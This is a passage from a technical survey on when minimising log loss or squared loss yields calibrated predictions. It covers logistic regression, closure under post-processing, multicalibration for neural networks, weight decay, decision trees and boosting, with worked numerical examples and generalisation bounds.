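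More parameters usually mean more tangent functions. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that in a sufficiently overparameterised network, these functions can generate every possible list of outputs on the training set. Every differentiable stationary point is then a global minimum of the training loss. A network at such a point fits the training data as well as any model could, but the theorem does not cover its predictions on new inputs.

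### When features guarantee calibration for all labels

In logistic regression, the tangent functions do not depend on the parameters. If every bounded function of the logit is a weighted sum of the features (counting the constant 1 as a feature), any finite minimiser is perfectly calibrated. This condition may not be necessary for a particular dataset, since a well-specified model is calibrated without it. But if the features are bounded and their distribution is fixed, the condition is necessary for the minimiser to be calibrated under every label distribution.

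The proof, worked out here, reuses the shift that produced the earlier counterexamples. Suppose that a logistic model f has logit g, and that some bounded function h(g) is not a weighted sum of the features. Let v be the weighted sum closest to h(g) in mean square, and let d = h(g) − v. Then d is not zero, and it is uncorrelated with every feature and averages zero. Because the features are bounded, d is bounded and f stays away from 0 and 1, so for a small enough s > 0 we can define the true probability as

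f*(x) = f(x) + s·d(x).

As in those counterexamples, f remains the minimiser. However,

E[(y − f)h(g)] = s·E[d·h(g)] = s·E[d²] > 0,

where the last equality holds because d is uncorrelated with v. So f is miscalibrated.

This severely restricts the features. For each t, the indicator of g = t is a bounded function of the logit. Since k features and a constant can generate at most k + 1 linearly independent functions, no model's logit can take more than k + 1 values. The features must divide the inputs into finitely many cells and allow a separate logit for each, because a set of weighted sums that contains every bounded function of its members also contains their squares and products, and therefore the indicator of each cell. The minimiser then predicts the frequency of label 1 in each cell.

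Even with only two yes-or-no features, a logistic model without an interaction term can be miscalibrated. Suppose it predicts disease from whether someone smokes and whether they are over 60. Its three coefficients usually can't match the true logits of all four groups. If the groups are equally common, raising the true risk by 0.05 for older smokers and younger non-smokers and lowering it by 0.05 for the other two groups doesn't change the fitted model. If the model was correct before, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.05. A fourth coefficient, for being both a smoker and over 60, would remove the error by letting the model fit each group's risk separately.

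The same construction often works for smooth nonlinear models. It starts from parameters at which the derivatives ∂g/∂θ_k are linearly independent, and shifts the truth by a small multiple of some d that is uncorrelated with all of them. The gradient stays at zero. With no shift, the loss curves upwards in every parameter direction. If the first and second derivatives of g are bounded, a small enough shift cannot reverse this, so the parameters are still a strict local minimum. The model is miscalibrated if d is correlated with a function of the logit. ReLU networks need a separate argument, because doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged, which makes the derivatives linearly dependent.

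### What familiar parameters contribute

#### The output bias

Most networks add a bias parameter b to the final logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to b is 1, so at a stationary point the network has the balance property of logistic regression, E[y − f] = 0, even if every other part of the model is wrong. This rules out a uniform bias in the predictions, which is the kind of miscalibration that is hardest to detect from the loss.

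The property is easily lost, because practitioners usually stop training early to prevent overfitting, at a point where the derivative with respect to b need not be zero. Wüthrich (2021) makes this observation in *The balance property in neural network modelling*. In insurance, many small errors in individual prices can then add up to a large error for the whole portfolio. His simplest remedy is to adjust b after training. A more thorough one is to freeze the hidden layers and fit a logistic regression to the outputs of the last hidden layer. The refit also makes the errors uncorrelated with each of those outputs, though it can bring back some overfitting.

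Wüthrich warns that any penalty on the size of the weights should leave out the bias. In his example, about 5 per cent of the French motor insurance policies in the training data had a claim. In a model with only a bias b, a penalty of 0.005b² would move the prediction from 5 to about 7.5 per cent, because it pulls the logit towards zero.

#### The overall scale

In a network with a linear last layer, the logit is a bias plus a weighted sum of the last hidden units. The derivative with respect to each output weight is the corresponding unit's output, so the logit is itself a tangent function. At a stationary point, therefore,

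E[(y − f)g] = 0.

A similar argument applies to all the weights together when the network is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by a > 0 multiplies the output by a^m for some fixed m. A ReLU network with m layers and no biases is an example. Differentiating with respect to a at a = 1 gives Σ_k θ_k ∂g/∂θ_k = m·g, so g is again a tangent function.

This equation implies that the network's temperature is already optimal. Temperature scaling is a recalibration method that divides every logit by the same constant T. The loss is convex in 1/T, and its derivative with respect to 1/T at T = 1 is −E[(y − f)g]. This is zero at a stationary point, so no other T gives a lower loss on the same distribution. If temperature scaling on new data lowers a network's expected loss, the network was not at a stationary point of the population loss, even if its training loss had converged.

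Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for squared loss in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* and call it self-orthogonality. The errors are uncorrelated with the last hidden layer and with the prediction itself. To test how much this protects someone who acts on the predictions, they trained a two-layer network to predict daily demand for rental bicycles and used its forecasts to choose staffing levels. Trusting the forecasts gave an average payoff of 0.474 on test data. When they replaced the outcomes with the least favourable ones for which the errors were still uncorrelated with the prediction, the payoff fell to 0.393. For an investment decision based on Californian house prices, it fell from 0.216 to 0.155. Miscalibration can therefore still lower the payoff when the scale is correct, because a correct scale rules out only errors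 that vary linearly with the prediction.

Some training methods are designed not to enforce this equation. *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) studies a variant of gradient descent that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the current weights. In a homogeneous network, that part controls only the overall scale. The method can therefore stop where the gradient is nonzero but parallel to the weights. At such a point, the decision boundary is stationary, but the temperature may be wrong. The paper nevertheless reports better calibration. One likely reason is that once a network classifies its whole training set correctly, enlarging its logits can keep lowering the training loss while making the network overconfident on new data. On the population loss, where the scale has a finite best value, removing this part of the gradient would not have this benefit.

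#### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty, (ρ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. At a stationary point of the total, the derivative of the unpenalised loss with respect to each weight θ_k is −ρθ_k instead of zero. If the output bias is exempt, multiplying the equation for each output weight by that weight and adding the results gives

E[(y − f)g] = ρ|w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared output weights. The right-hand side is positive unless they are all zero, so enlarging the logits slightly would lower the unpenalised loss. In this sense the model is underconfident on the distribution used for training.

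In the earlier example, two equally common types of patient have true risks of 0.2 and 0.8. If the model gives them logits of −w and w, with a penalty of (ρ/2)w², the stationary point satisfies 0.8 − σ(w) = ρw. The predictions are 0.29 and 0.71 with ρ = 0.1, and 0.21 and 0.79 with ρ = 0.01. The penalty has little effect when ρ is small. This agrees with the tangent-function bound, because the gradient of the unpenalised loss at the stationary point has norm ρ times the norm of the penalised weights.

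A larger penalty does not always increase the smCE. In this example, the smCE peaks at about 0.023, when the predictions are 0.35 and 0.65, and falls to zero as they approach the base rate. The ECE keeps rising towards 0.3, and drops to zero only if the predictions become exactly equal. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) reports a similar effect in experiments with kernel logistic regression, which uses a flexible set of functions instead of a fixed list of features. As the penalty became extremely large, the predictor approached the base rate, and both its smCE and its binned ECE approached zero. Penalties this strong also remove the information in the predictions.

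### Calibration without a stationary point

A zero gradient is not necessary for good calibration either. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy with noisy labels. They proved that with enough data, a large enough network and a suitable stopping time, the predictions come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. The network is then nearly calibrated, although training stopped before the training loss reached a minimum. Early stopping may still upset the exact balance that Wüthrich wants.

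*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for logistic regression with more parameters than examples. If the model is well specified, gradient descent with the best stopping time approaches the true probabilities as the amount of data grows, and that stopping time must be finite. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows that training passes through a well-calibrated model but doesn't give a practical rule for when to stop.

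## Which model families and training objectives guarantee calibration on the population?

Logistic regression finds the lowest population loss in its model family and can still be miscalibrated, so a guarantee of calibration has to come from the family. The simplest property that provides it is closure under post-processing, which means that whenever the family contains f, it also contains κ∘f for every allowed κ. For squared loss, the allowed κ are the non-decreasing functions whose slope never exceeds 2.

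Suppose that the squared loss of f is within ε of the lowest in a closed family. Since κ∘f is also a member, its loss can be at most ε below that of f. Therefore

gap(f) ≤ ε and smCE(f) ≤ √ε,

and an exact minimiser is perfectly calibrated. For cross-entropy, the family of logits must be closed under the allowed updates of the logit, and the dual smCE is then at most √(ε/2). Neither argument mentions f*. The family of constant predictors is closed, for example, and its minimiser is the base rate.

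### Trees, histograms and weighted sums

A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf and predicts that leaf's value. Błasiok and colleagues point out that post-processing a tree only relabels its leaves, so if the leaf values are unrestricted, the family is closed under every κ, including discontinuous ones. Once the leaf values minimise the loss, each leaf predicts the frequency of label 1 among its inputs, so the tree is calibrated even if its questions tell us nothing about the label. Because the family admits every κ, a tree whose squared loss is within ε of the loss of its best relabelling has an ECE, and not just an smCE, of at most √ε.

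A histogram on a fixed partition is a tree whose splits are fixed in advance. In the example of the overlapping classes, a histogram with one cell for x < 0 and another for x > 0 predicts 0.25 and 0.75. It is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.562. The best logistic curve has a log loss of 0.424 and an ECE of 0.12, so the closed family gives better calibration here but a higher log loss.

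Logistic regression is closed under changes of the logit from t to At + B, but not under other Lipschitz changes. Replacing σ with an arbitrary non-decreasing function u removes this limitation. The predictors u(w·x), where w·x is a weighted sum of the features, are closed under every non-decreasing κ, because κ∘u is also non-decreasing. The minimiser is calibrated even if w is fixed at a poor value. In both earlier logistic counterexamples, the true probability never falls as x increases, so this family contains f* and minimising the loss recovers it. Capping the slope of u would break closure, since κ can double the slope.

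| Family | Post-processing it can absorb | Squared-loss minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or histogram with free values | every κ | calibrated |
| Non-decreasing function of a weighted sum | every non-decreasing κ | calibrated |
| Logistic regression | At + B on the logit | may be miscalibrated |
| ReLU network of fixed size | whatever its existing units allow | may be miscalibrated |

Most tree-based software fits sums of trees. Unlike with a single tree, relabelling the predictions of a sum can take it outside the model family. Suppose one tree splits only on whether a person smokes and another only on whether they are over 60. Their sum has no interaction term, like the earlier logistic model with these two features, so relabelling its predictions generally gives a predictor that is not in the family.

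*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates a given predictor f₀ by adding a sum of depth-two trees, chosen to minimise squared loss. Each tree splits once on whether f₀(x) exceeds a threshold and once on membership of a group. With one group, or several that do not overlap, the sum can be any function of f₀ and the group, so the family is closed. It is not closed when groups overlap, so the theorem needs an extra assumption, called loss saturation, that running the whole procedure again with the new predictions in place of f₀ would lower the loss by at most a small amount ε. The calibration error within each group, after rounding the predictions to finitely many values, is then at most the square root of ε plus the loss added by rounding.

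The smoking example shows that the assumption is needed. Let f₀ be constant, and let the true risks of the four equally common groups depart from an additive pattern by 0.05, as before. One pass leaves an ECE of 0.05. A second pass can split on the four new predictions and correct them all, which lowers the squared loss by 0.05² = 0.0025. The theorem's bound is therefore √0.0025 = 0.05, which equals the ECE after one pass. Jin and colleagues found that a second pass gained very little on any of their datasets.

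### How many units a neural network needs

A network of fixed size is not closed, because computing κ takes extra units. The number of units is modest. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal parts, and replace a 1-Lipschitz function h by the function ĥ that agrees with h at the division points and is straight between them. Then ĥ is still 1-Lipschitz, it differs from h by at most 1/(2m), and m ReLU units compute it:

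ĥ(v) = h(0) + Σ αᵢ · max(0, v − i/m), for i from 0 to m − 1.

Every allowed κ equals v plus a 1-Lipschitz function, and the same units can also represent the v term. Approximating κ to within ε therefore takes about 1/(2ε) units, or 50 for ε = 0.01.

General theorems give similar or better counts. For one hidden layer, a lemma in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) gives a bound of 150 units in this case. With six layers, on the order of 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) units are enough, according to *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016). *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) shows that if width W and depth L can both grow, the worst error is at most of order 1/(W²L² log W). The product WL therefore need only grow like 1/√ε.

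It is more economical to approximate the bet h in the definition of smCE than to approximate κ. Suppose that no update of the form v + βĥ(v), clipped to lie between 0 and 1, lowers the squared loss of f by more than γ. By the earlier proof, E[(y − f)ĥ(f)] is then at most √γ. Replacing ĥ by h changes this expectation by at most 1/(2m), so

smCE(f) ≤ √γ + 1/(2m).

With 50 units for ĥ and two for the clipping, smCE is at most 0.01 + √γ. If we approximated κ to within 0.01 instead, the loss could be wrong by up to 0.02, so we could only bound smCE by about 0.14. For cross-entropy with logits between −10 and 10, the same accuracy of 0.01 takes 250 units, because the bets range over a longer interval.

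The family of ReLU networks of all finite sizes is closed under all of these updates. But it can also approximate f* as closely as we like, so its near-minimisers are calibrated because they are close to f*. Closure adds to this guarantee only when the objective limits the size of the network.

### Penalising complexity

Błasiok and colleagues limit size with a penalty. Let μ(f) ≥ 0 measure the complexity of f, and suppose that training minimises

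E[(y − f(x))²] + λμ(f)

over a closed family, for some λ > 0. This is structural risk minimisation, a standard way to trade fit against complexity. Suppose also that post-processing is cheap, in the sense that μ(κ∘f) ≤ μ(f) + 1 for every f in the family and every allowed κ. Since the minimiser f does at least as well as κ∘f,

E[(y − f)²] + λμ(f) ≤ E[(y − κ(f))²] + λμ(κ∘f) ≤ E[(y − κ(f))²] + λμ(f) + λ.

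Cancelling λμ(f) gives gap(f) ≤ λ, and hence smCE(f) ≤ √λ. For example, if λ = 0.0001, smCE(f) is at most 0.01. If post-processing increases μ by up to b instead of 1, the bound on the gap becomes bλ, and an optimiser that misses the minimum by ε adds ε to that bound.

The penalty also limits the complexity of the solution. The constant predictor 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4, so if its complexity is zero, every minimiser has a complexity of at most 1/(4λ), which is 2,500 in this example.

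#### Penalties that meet the condition

Relabelling a tree never increases its number of leaves or its depth, so it never increases a penalty on either. Such a penalty may produce a much smaller tree, but the tree is perfectly calibrated for every λ.

If μ counts the units of a ReLU network, an update with m pieces costs m + 2 units, and the bound becomes

smCE(f) ≤ √(λ(m + 2)) + 1/(2m).

This holds for every m, and choosing m close to λ^(−1/3) makes the right-hand side about 1.5·λ^(1/3). A penalty of one millionth per unit guarantees an smCE of at most about 0.015. If μ counts layers instead, each update adds two layers for any m, provided the layers are wide enough to hold m units. Błasiok and colleagues conclude from the role of composition that depth matters for calibration. Counting units shows that increasing width can also improve calibration, at a slightly worse rate.

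Weight decay, the most common penalty, is harder to assess. The relevant complexity of a function g is its representation cost R(g), the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute g. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 2^(1/L) doubles the output, so R(2g) = 2^(2/L)·R(g). Doubling the logits is an allowed update if no logit exceeds 4 in absolute value, and it raises R by R(g) when L = 2 and by 0.15·R(g) when L = 10. Since R(g) can be arbitrarily large, no fixed b bounds these increases.

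Greater depth helps because the penalty adds up across layers while the effect on the output multiplies. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) contrasts such additive penalties with true norms, for which doubling a function always doubles the cost. A norm would therefore fail the condition at every depth. (Norm penalties in kernel methods need a separate argument, which is best made for finite samples.)

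The increase may stay bounded in the limit of infinite depth. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) proves that R(g)/L approaches a quantity that behaves like the rank of a matrix and that composition cannot raise. This quantity is 1 for a single output that is not constant, so R(g) is close to L and doubling the output adds about L(2^(2/L) − 1), which tends to 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) shows that the next term in the expansion of R(κ∘g) is at most the sum of the corresponding terms for κ and g if all three functions have the same rank, which they do here unless one of them is constant.

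That is close to the condition we need, but the expansion describes a fixed function as the depth grows, whereas the function that minimises a penalised loss changes with the depth. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) lists how this cost behaves on functions built by composition as an open question. No result yet shows that weight decay satisfies the assumption for networks of ordinary depth.

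The same gap affects an explanation Błasiok and colleagues offer for calibration in networks trained without an explicit penalty. Many theorists suspect that stochastic gradient descent behaves as if it minimised the loss plus some hidden complexity term. If so, and if post-processing raises that term only slightly, the trained network is nearly calibrated. Nobody has identified the term, so neither assumption can be checked.

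### Enlarging the model until the gain is small

Minimising a loss with a complexity penalty compares models of every size at once. Błasiok and colleagues also describe a procedure that compares two sizes at a time, much as an engineer might add a layer, retrain, and keep the larger network only if it is clearly better. Let OPT(s) be the lowest squared loss among models of complexity at most s, and suppose that post-processing adds at most b to a model's complexity.

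1. Find the best model of complexity at most s and the best of complexity at most s + b.
2. If the larger one lowers the loss by more than α, increase s by b and repeat.
3. Otherwise, return the smaller one.

Each enlargement lowers the loss by more than α, and the loss starts at 1 or less, so there are at most 1/α enlargements. The procedure returns a model f with a gap of at most α. Otherwise some κ∘f, with complexity at most s + b, would have a loss more than α below OPT(s), and the procedure would have continued. Hence smCE(f) ≤ √α.

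For α = 0.01, this means at most 100 enlargements and an smCE of at most 0.1. If the constant 1/2 is available at the start, the initial loss is at most 1/4 and the limit falls to 25 enlargements. Getting the smCE down to at most 0.01 requires α = 0.0001, which raises that limit to 2,500 enlargements.

The procedure can stop far from the best available model. Suppose that the label indicates whether the number of ones among ten fair random bits is odd, and that complexity is the number of bits a model may read. A model that reads nine bits or fewer cannot do better than always predicting 1/2. Starting from zero bits with b = 1, the procedure therefore stops at once. Its constant prediction is perfectly calibrated, as the theorem guarantees, but has a loss of 1/4, while a model that reads all ten bits has a loss of zero.

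Błasiok and colleagues propose an alternative, minimising OPT(s) + (α/b)s over all s, which gives the same bound on smCE and avoids this problem. With α = 0.01, the ten-bit model has a total of 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is less than 0.25. However, this method requires finding the best model of every size up to the limit of 25.

Neither method requires exact minimisers. If each search comes within ε of OPT, the gap after stopping is at most α + ε. Błasiok and colleagues note that the argument requires even less, since the larger model only has to match the best post-processing of the smaller one. Training the larger model could start from the smaller network with an extra layer that initially changes nothing.

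#### Using the old prediction as a feature

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) avoid searching over large models. In each round, a learner from a simple class takes the features x and the current prediction f(x) as input, and minimises squared loss to produce the next predictor. The class stays the same, but the predictor becomes more complex because it contains all the earlier ones. If each round's loss is within τ of the lowest achievable in the class, and the procedure stops when a round lowers the loss by less than α − τ, it makes at most 1/(α − τ) updates. When it stops, no member of the class could lower the loss by α or more.

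The guarantee depends on which updates the class contains. If the class allows adding any multiple of any 1-Lipschitz function of the current prediction, the general theorem implies smCE ≤ √α. If it allows adding multiples of chosen functions of x, the errors are nearly uncorrelated with those functions, a property called multiaccuracy. Multicalibration requires updates that depend on both x and the current prediction.

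Globus-Harris and Livni Navon derive multicalibration by dividing the predictions into K bins and rounding each prediction to its bin's average, once, after the last round. For test functions with values between −1 and 1, their bounds are

- K√α + 1/K if each update can change the predictions in only one bin;
- √α + 1/K if an update can raise some bins and lower others at the same time.

With K = 100 and α = 0.0001, the two bounds are 1.01 and 0.02, and the first guarantees nothing. A richer class gives a far better guarantee from the same stopping rule, but it is harder to search. They also prove that calibration at each exact prediction requires the final rounding, for the same reason that ECE is discontinuous. The bound on smCE needs no rounding.

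### Large networks and multicalibration

Multicalibration can also follow from minimising the loss once, over networks of a fixed size. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider all ReLU networks with n nodes and outputs between 0 and 1. Let c(x, v) be any test function with values between −1 and 1 that a network with k nodes can compute from an input and a prediction. Their theorem states that for every distribution, every k and every α > 0, all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n have the following property. If the squared loss of f is within ε of the lowest among n-node networks, then

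|E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))]| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every such c. The family need not contain f* or anything near it. Earlier results that derived this kind of guarantee from loss minimisation, such as that of Liu and colleagues, applied only to predictors close to the true probabilities.

#### The counting argument

Suppose that some test c has E[c(y − f)] = β. As in the proof for smCE, replacing f by f + βc, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, lowers the squared loss by at least β². The new predictor needs n nodes for f, k for c and two for the clipping, so it is a network of size n + k + 2. Writing OPT(n) for the lowest loss at size n, we get

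β² ≤ [OPT(n) + ε] − OPT(n + k + 2).

If the k + 2 extra nodes lower the optimum by at most α, then β² ≤ α + ε, as claimed. A size is exceptional if the extra nodes lower the optimum by more than α.

We can bound the number of exceptional sizes by grouping them by their remainder on division by k + 2. Two sizes in the same group are at least k + 2 apart, so the falls in OPT that begin at them do not overlap. OPT never rises and stays between 0 and 1, so the falls in each group add up to at most 1. Each group therefore contains at most 1/α exceptional sizes, and the k + 2 groups together contain at most (k + 2)/α.

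Ordinary calibration is a special case. A network with 51 nodes can compute any bet ĥ with 50 pieces, so α = 0.0001 and ε = 0 give an smCE of at most 0.02. At most 530,000 sizes are exceptional, which is 5.3 per cent of the sizes up to ten million. The theorem allows every size below 530,000 nodes to be exceptional. Small groups require a much smaller α. To keep the bias below 0.1 in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, the error has to be below 0.001, so α must be one millionth. With k = 98, up to 100 million sizes could then be exceptional.

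The theorem extends to other smooth proper losses. For cross-entropy, the error exceeds √((α + ε)/2) at no more than (ln 2)(k + 1)/α sizes.

#### Why exceptional sizes exist

It is easy to construct examples of exceptional network sizes. In the earlier three-point example, the true probabilities are 0.238, 0.262 and 1. A one-node network computes max(0, wx + b), and the one with the lowest loss predicts 0, 0.262 and 1. Its smCE is 0.079, because it underestimates the probability at x = −1 by 0.238. Adding a second node removes this error and lowers the loss by 0.019. Size 1 is therefore exceptional, even though this network minimises the loss over all one-node networks.

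Błasiok and colleagues give an example with about as many exceptional sizes as the counting argument allows. They replace networks with juntas, functions that depend on only n of the input bits, and multicalibration with multiaccuracy. The label is the majority of m fair bits, for an odd m. If a model leaves k of these bits unread, the label is correlated with the majority of those k bits, but the model can't be. With 101 bits, a model that reads 100 still has an error of 0.04 when tested against the remaining bit, so every size from 0 to 100 is exceptional at that accuracy. In general, the number of exceptional sizes is at least k/(6π²α), which is within a factor of about 59 of the upper bound for juntas, k/α.

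The example concerns subgroups, though, not calibration. Applying κ to a junta does not make it depend on more bits, so the best junta of every size is perfectly calibrated. The example also leaves open whether the bound for networks is tight, but it shows that any better bound must use some property of networks beyond how much composition increases their size.

Penalising size removes the exceptions. If training chooses n and f together to minimise the loss plus αn/(k + 2), the argument for structural risk minimisation applies, and the error is at most √(α + ε) at the selected size. In the three-point example, training selects the two-node network for any penalty below 0.019 per node. Even without a penalty, choosing n at random from a wide range makes an exceptional size unlikely. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that architecture choices in practice may be arbitrary enough to have this effect.

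#### What exact minimisation assumes

These results all require a network whose population loss is close to the global minimum for its size. The shortfall ε enters the error bound under the square root, so with α = 0.0001, missing the minimum by 0.001 raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.033. No known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find such a network, so Jin and colleagues object that the theorem is non-constructive. The original paper states that the result does not cover stochastic gradient descent, and warns against concluding that optimisation alone ensures fairness.

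Linear models allow efficient minimisation but are not closed under the necessary updates. Decision trees are closed under them if allowed to grow, but there is no provably efficient algorithm for minimising squared loss over trees. The paper leaves open whether any family combines efficient minimisation with useful multicalibration. If calibration alone is enough, a histogram on fixed cells provides it and allows efficient minimisation.

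### Is closure necessary?

For a single distribution, the model family need not be closed under post-processing for the loss minimiser to be calibrated. A well-specified logistic model is calibrated although its family is not closed, and so is a fixed network architecture that can represent the true conditional probability f*. Calibration depends only on whether post-processing the minimiser's predictions could reduce the loss further.

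Suppose there are finitely many inputs, each with positive probability, and the family contains the limits of its members. Then closure under non-decreasing κ is necessary as well as sufficient if the minimiser must be calibrated for every possible f*. The proof, worked out here, moves from a member f towards κ∘f in small steps.

Let κ be a strictly increasing function that changes the predictions of f, a member of the family, only slightly, and suppose the true probabilities are f* = κ∘f. The family's squared-loss minimiser f′ is at least as close to f* as f is, so it is close to f and gives different predictions to any two inputs whose predictions under f differ. Inputs that share a prediction under f′ therefore share one under f, and so have the same true probability. Since f′ is calibrated by assumption, it equals f*, so κ∘f belongs to the family. Repeating the step reaches every strictly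 increasing κ, and taking limits adds the non-decreasing ones.

A network with a fixed number of parameters, p, cannot satisfy this condition on a large set of inputs. If it gives different predictions to N inputs, the increasing functions of those predictions form an N-dimensional set, but varying the network's parameters can produce a set of at most p dimensions. When N exceeds p, there are label probabilities for which the best network of that size is miscalibrated. This can happen at every network size, but for any given distribution and accuracy, it happens at only a limited number of sizes.

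## What survives when training uses finite data?

Training minimises the average loss over a sample of n examples, but the guarantees so far concern the population loss. Much of the theory also applies to the sample, because the equivalence between smCE and the post-processing gap holds for every distribution, including the one that gives each training example a weight of 1/n. If no allowed post-processing lowers the squared loss on the training sample by more than ε, the training smCE is at most √ε. The difference between the population smCE and the training smCE, called the generalisation gap, can be large even when the training smCE is zero.

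### A tree that memorises its labels

Suppose the data on the two equally common types of patient, with disease risks of 0.2 and 0.8, also record each patient's exact time of birth. A decision tree splits first on type and then on time of birth, until every leaf contains a single training patient. It predicts every training label exactly, so every error y − f(x) is zero, and so are the loss, ECE and smCE on the training data.

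A new type A patient falls into the leaf of another type A patient and gets that patient's label as a prediction, which is 1 with probability 0.2. Most new patients with a prediction of 1 are type B, but only 68 per cent of all those with that prediction are ill. Among those with a prediction of 0, 32 per cent are ill.

| Fully grown tree | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0 | 0.32 |
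| ECE | 0 | 0.32 |
| smCE | 0 | 0.16 |

The loss on new patients is twice that of the ground truth and higher than the base-rate predictor's loss of 0.25. More data would not help, because the tree would grow more leaves. For any predictor that outputs only 0 and 1, the ECE equals the error rate. The smCE is at least half the error rate, because the bet h(0) = ½, h(1) = −½ achieves that value.

A tree that splits only on type does not have this problem, because each of its two predictions averages many labels. The prediction of a leaf with 100 training patients differs from the true frequency by at most 0.05 on average.

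### A bound for the whole family

Błasiok and colleagues proved in their work on distance from calibration that, for a predictor chosen before the sample is drawn, the smCE on n examples differs from the population smCE by an amount of order 1/√n. Training uses the sample to choose the predictor, so we need a bound that holds for every predictor in the family at once.

A short argument, worked out here, shows how the size of the family matters. Replacing one example changes a given predictor's smCE on the sample by at most 2/n. For a family of N predictors, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that depend only slightly on each example, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

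|population smCE − training smCE| ≤ C/√n + √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n)

for all N predictors, where C is a universal constant. An infinite family needs one more step. We choose N predictors such that every member of the family is within ε of one of them on every input. Moving predictions by at most ε changes smCE by at most 2ε, both on the sample and on the population, so the bound increases by 4ε.

For example, a network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^16,000 predictors. The second term is then about 0.15 with a million examples and 0.05 with ten million.

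*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, by Futami and Nitanda, gives a sharper version that combines all values of ε. Its bound on the generalisation gap is of order

R·(log n)² + 1/√n,

where R is the Rademacher complexity, the largest correlation that members of the family can achieve with random labels of ±1, on average. Fully grown trees can fit any labels, so R stays near ½ and the bound is useless. If R is of order 1/√n, as it is for weighted sums of bounded features with bounded weights, the gap vanishes as n grows. Searching over the Lipschitz functions h in the definition of smCE adds only the term 1/√n.

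### Gradient-boosted trees

The training smCE must also be small. On the sample, as on the population, the errors y_i − f(x_i) are the negative functional gradient of cross-entropy. The dual smCE is the largest correlation between these errors and an allowed function h of the logit. Boosting reduces such correlations directly by repeatedly fitting a simple function to the errors and adding it to the logit.

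Futami and Nitanda analyse a version that starts from a logit of zero. Step t finds the tree ψ, with outputs between −B and B, that correlates best with the current errors, and moves the logit from g to (1 − w)g + wψ, where w = 1/(t + 2). They prove that if the trees are at least as deep as the number of input features, d, and B is at least 2, then at some point in the first T steps the training dual smCE is at most a constant times B²/T.

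The argument compares ψ with the current model. Let

D = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) (ψ(x_i) − g(x_i)).

Standard results for this kind of algorithm show that the smallest D so far falls at a rate of about 1/T. Now suppose that g + h(g) is a weighted average of allowed trees. None of those trees correlates better with the errors than ψ does, so neither does their average. Substituting g + h(g) for ψ therefore gives

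(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) h(g(x_i)) ≤ D.

The depth condition is meant to justify the supposition, because combinations of trees of depth d can reproduce any function on the training inputs. Some such condition is necessary. In the earlier example with smoking and age, trees with a single split cannot represent an interaction, so the ECE would stay at 0.05 however many trees we added. Trees of depth two would remove this error.

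Depth alone is not enough, however, and the theorem cannot hold as stated. Suppose every training label is 1 and B = 2. A weighted average of the trees never exceeds 2, so no prediction exceeds σ(2) = 0.88, and the constant function h = 1 shows that the dual smCE is at least 0.12 after any number of steps. The proof relies on the trees in g having a total weight of at most ½, which would leave room for h(g), but with these step sizes their total weight after T steps is T/(T + 1). The proof also chooses a different combination of trees for each training example, but the same combination must work for all of them. The conclusion follows if B is large enough for g + h(g) to remain an average of allowed trees, though a larger B slows convergence.

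The generalisation gap is a more serious obstacle in practice. For trees of depth m trained on n examples, the bound contains a term of order √(2^m/n), ignoring logarithms, and the theorem requires m to be at least d, the number of features. Futami and Nitanda use a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, so this term would fall below 1 only with more than a billion examples. Their corollary that about ε⁻² examples are enough for an smCE of ε treats 2^m as a constant.

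Their experiments suggest that shallow trees can also work. On 200 examples from two overlapping classes with two features, the training smCE fell as boosting continued, but the test smCE did not reliably improve. When they increased the sample size n and let the number of steps grow in proportion to √n, the test smCE fell too. Trees of depth one gave similar results, and on the breast cancer data the training smCE fell steadily with trees of depth 3 and of depth 30.

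### Kernel boosting and two-layer networks

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods use weighted sums of the functions k(x_i, ·), one for each training input. These sums and their limits form a space with a norm, which is larger for functions that are larger or vary more sharply. Kernel boosting replaces the tree with a smoothed version of the errors, so that each step adds

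w · (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) k(x_i, ·)

to the logit.

The guarantee assumes that the training labels are separable with margin γ. This means that some function in the space, with norm at most 1, is at least γ wherever the label is 1 and at most −γ wherever it is 0. By the earlier argument for separable data, the average size of the errors is then at most 1/γ times the norm of the smoothed errors. After T steps of size w, that norm has fallen to order 1/√(wT) at some step. Meanwhile the norm of the logit can grow to order √(wT), which increases the generalisation gap. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the population smCE is

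1/(γ√(wT)) + √(wT/n).

The two terms are equal when wT = √n/γ, and each is then (γ²n)^(−1/4). Guaranteeing an smCE of ε therefore takes about γ⁻²ε⁻⁴ examples. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 16 million.

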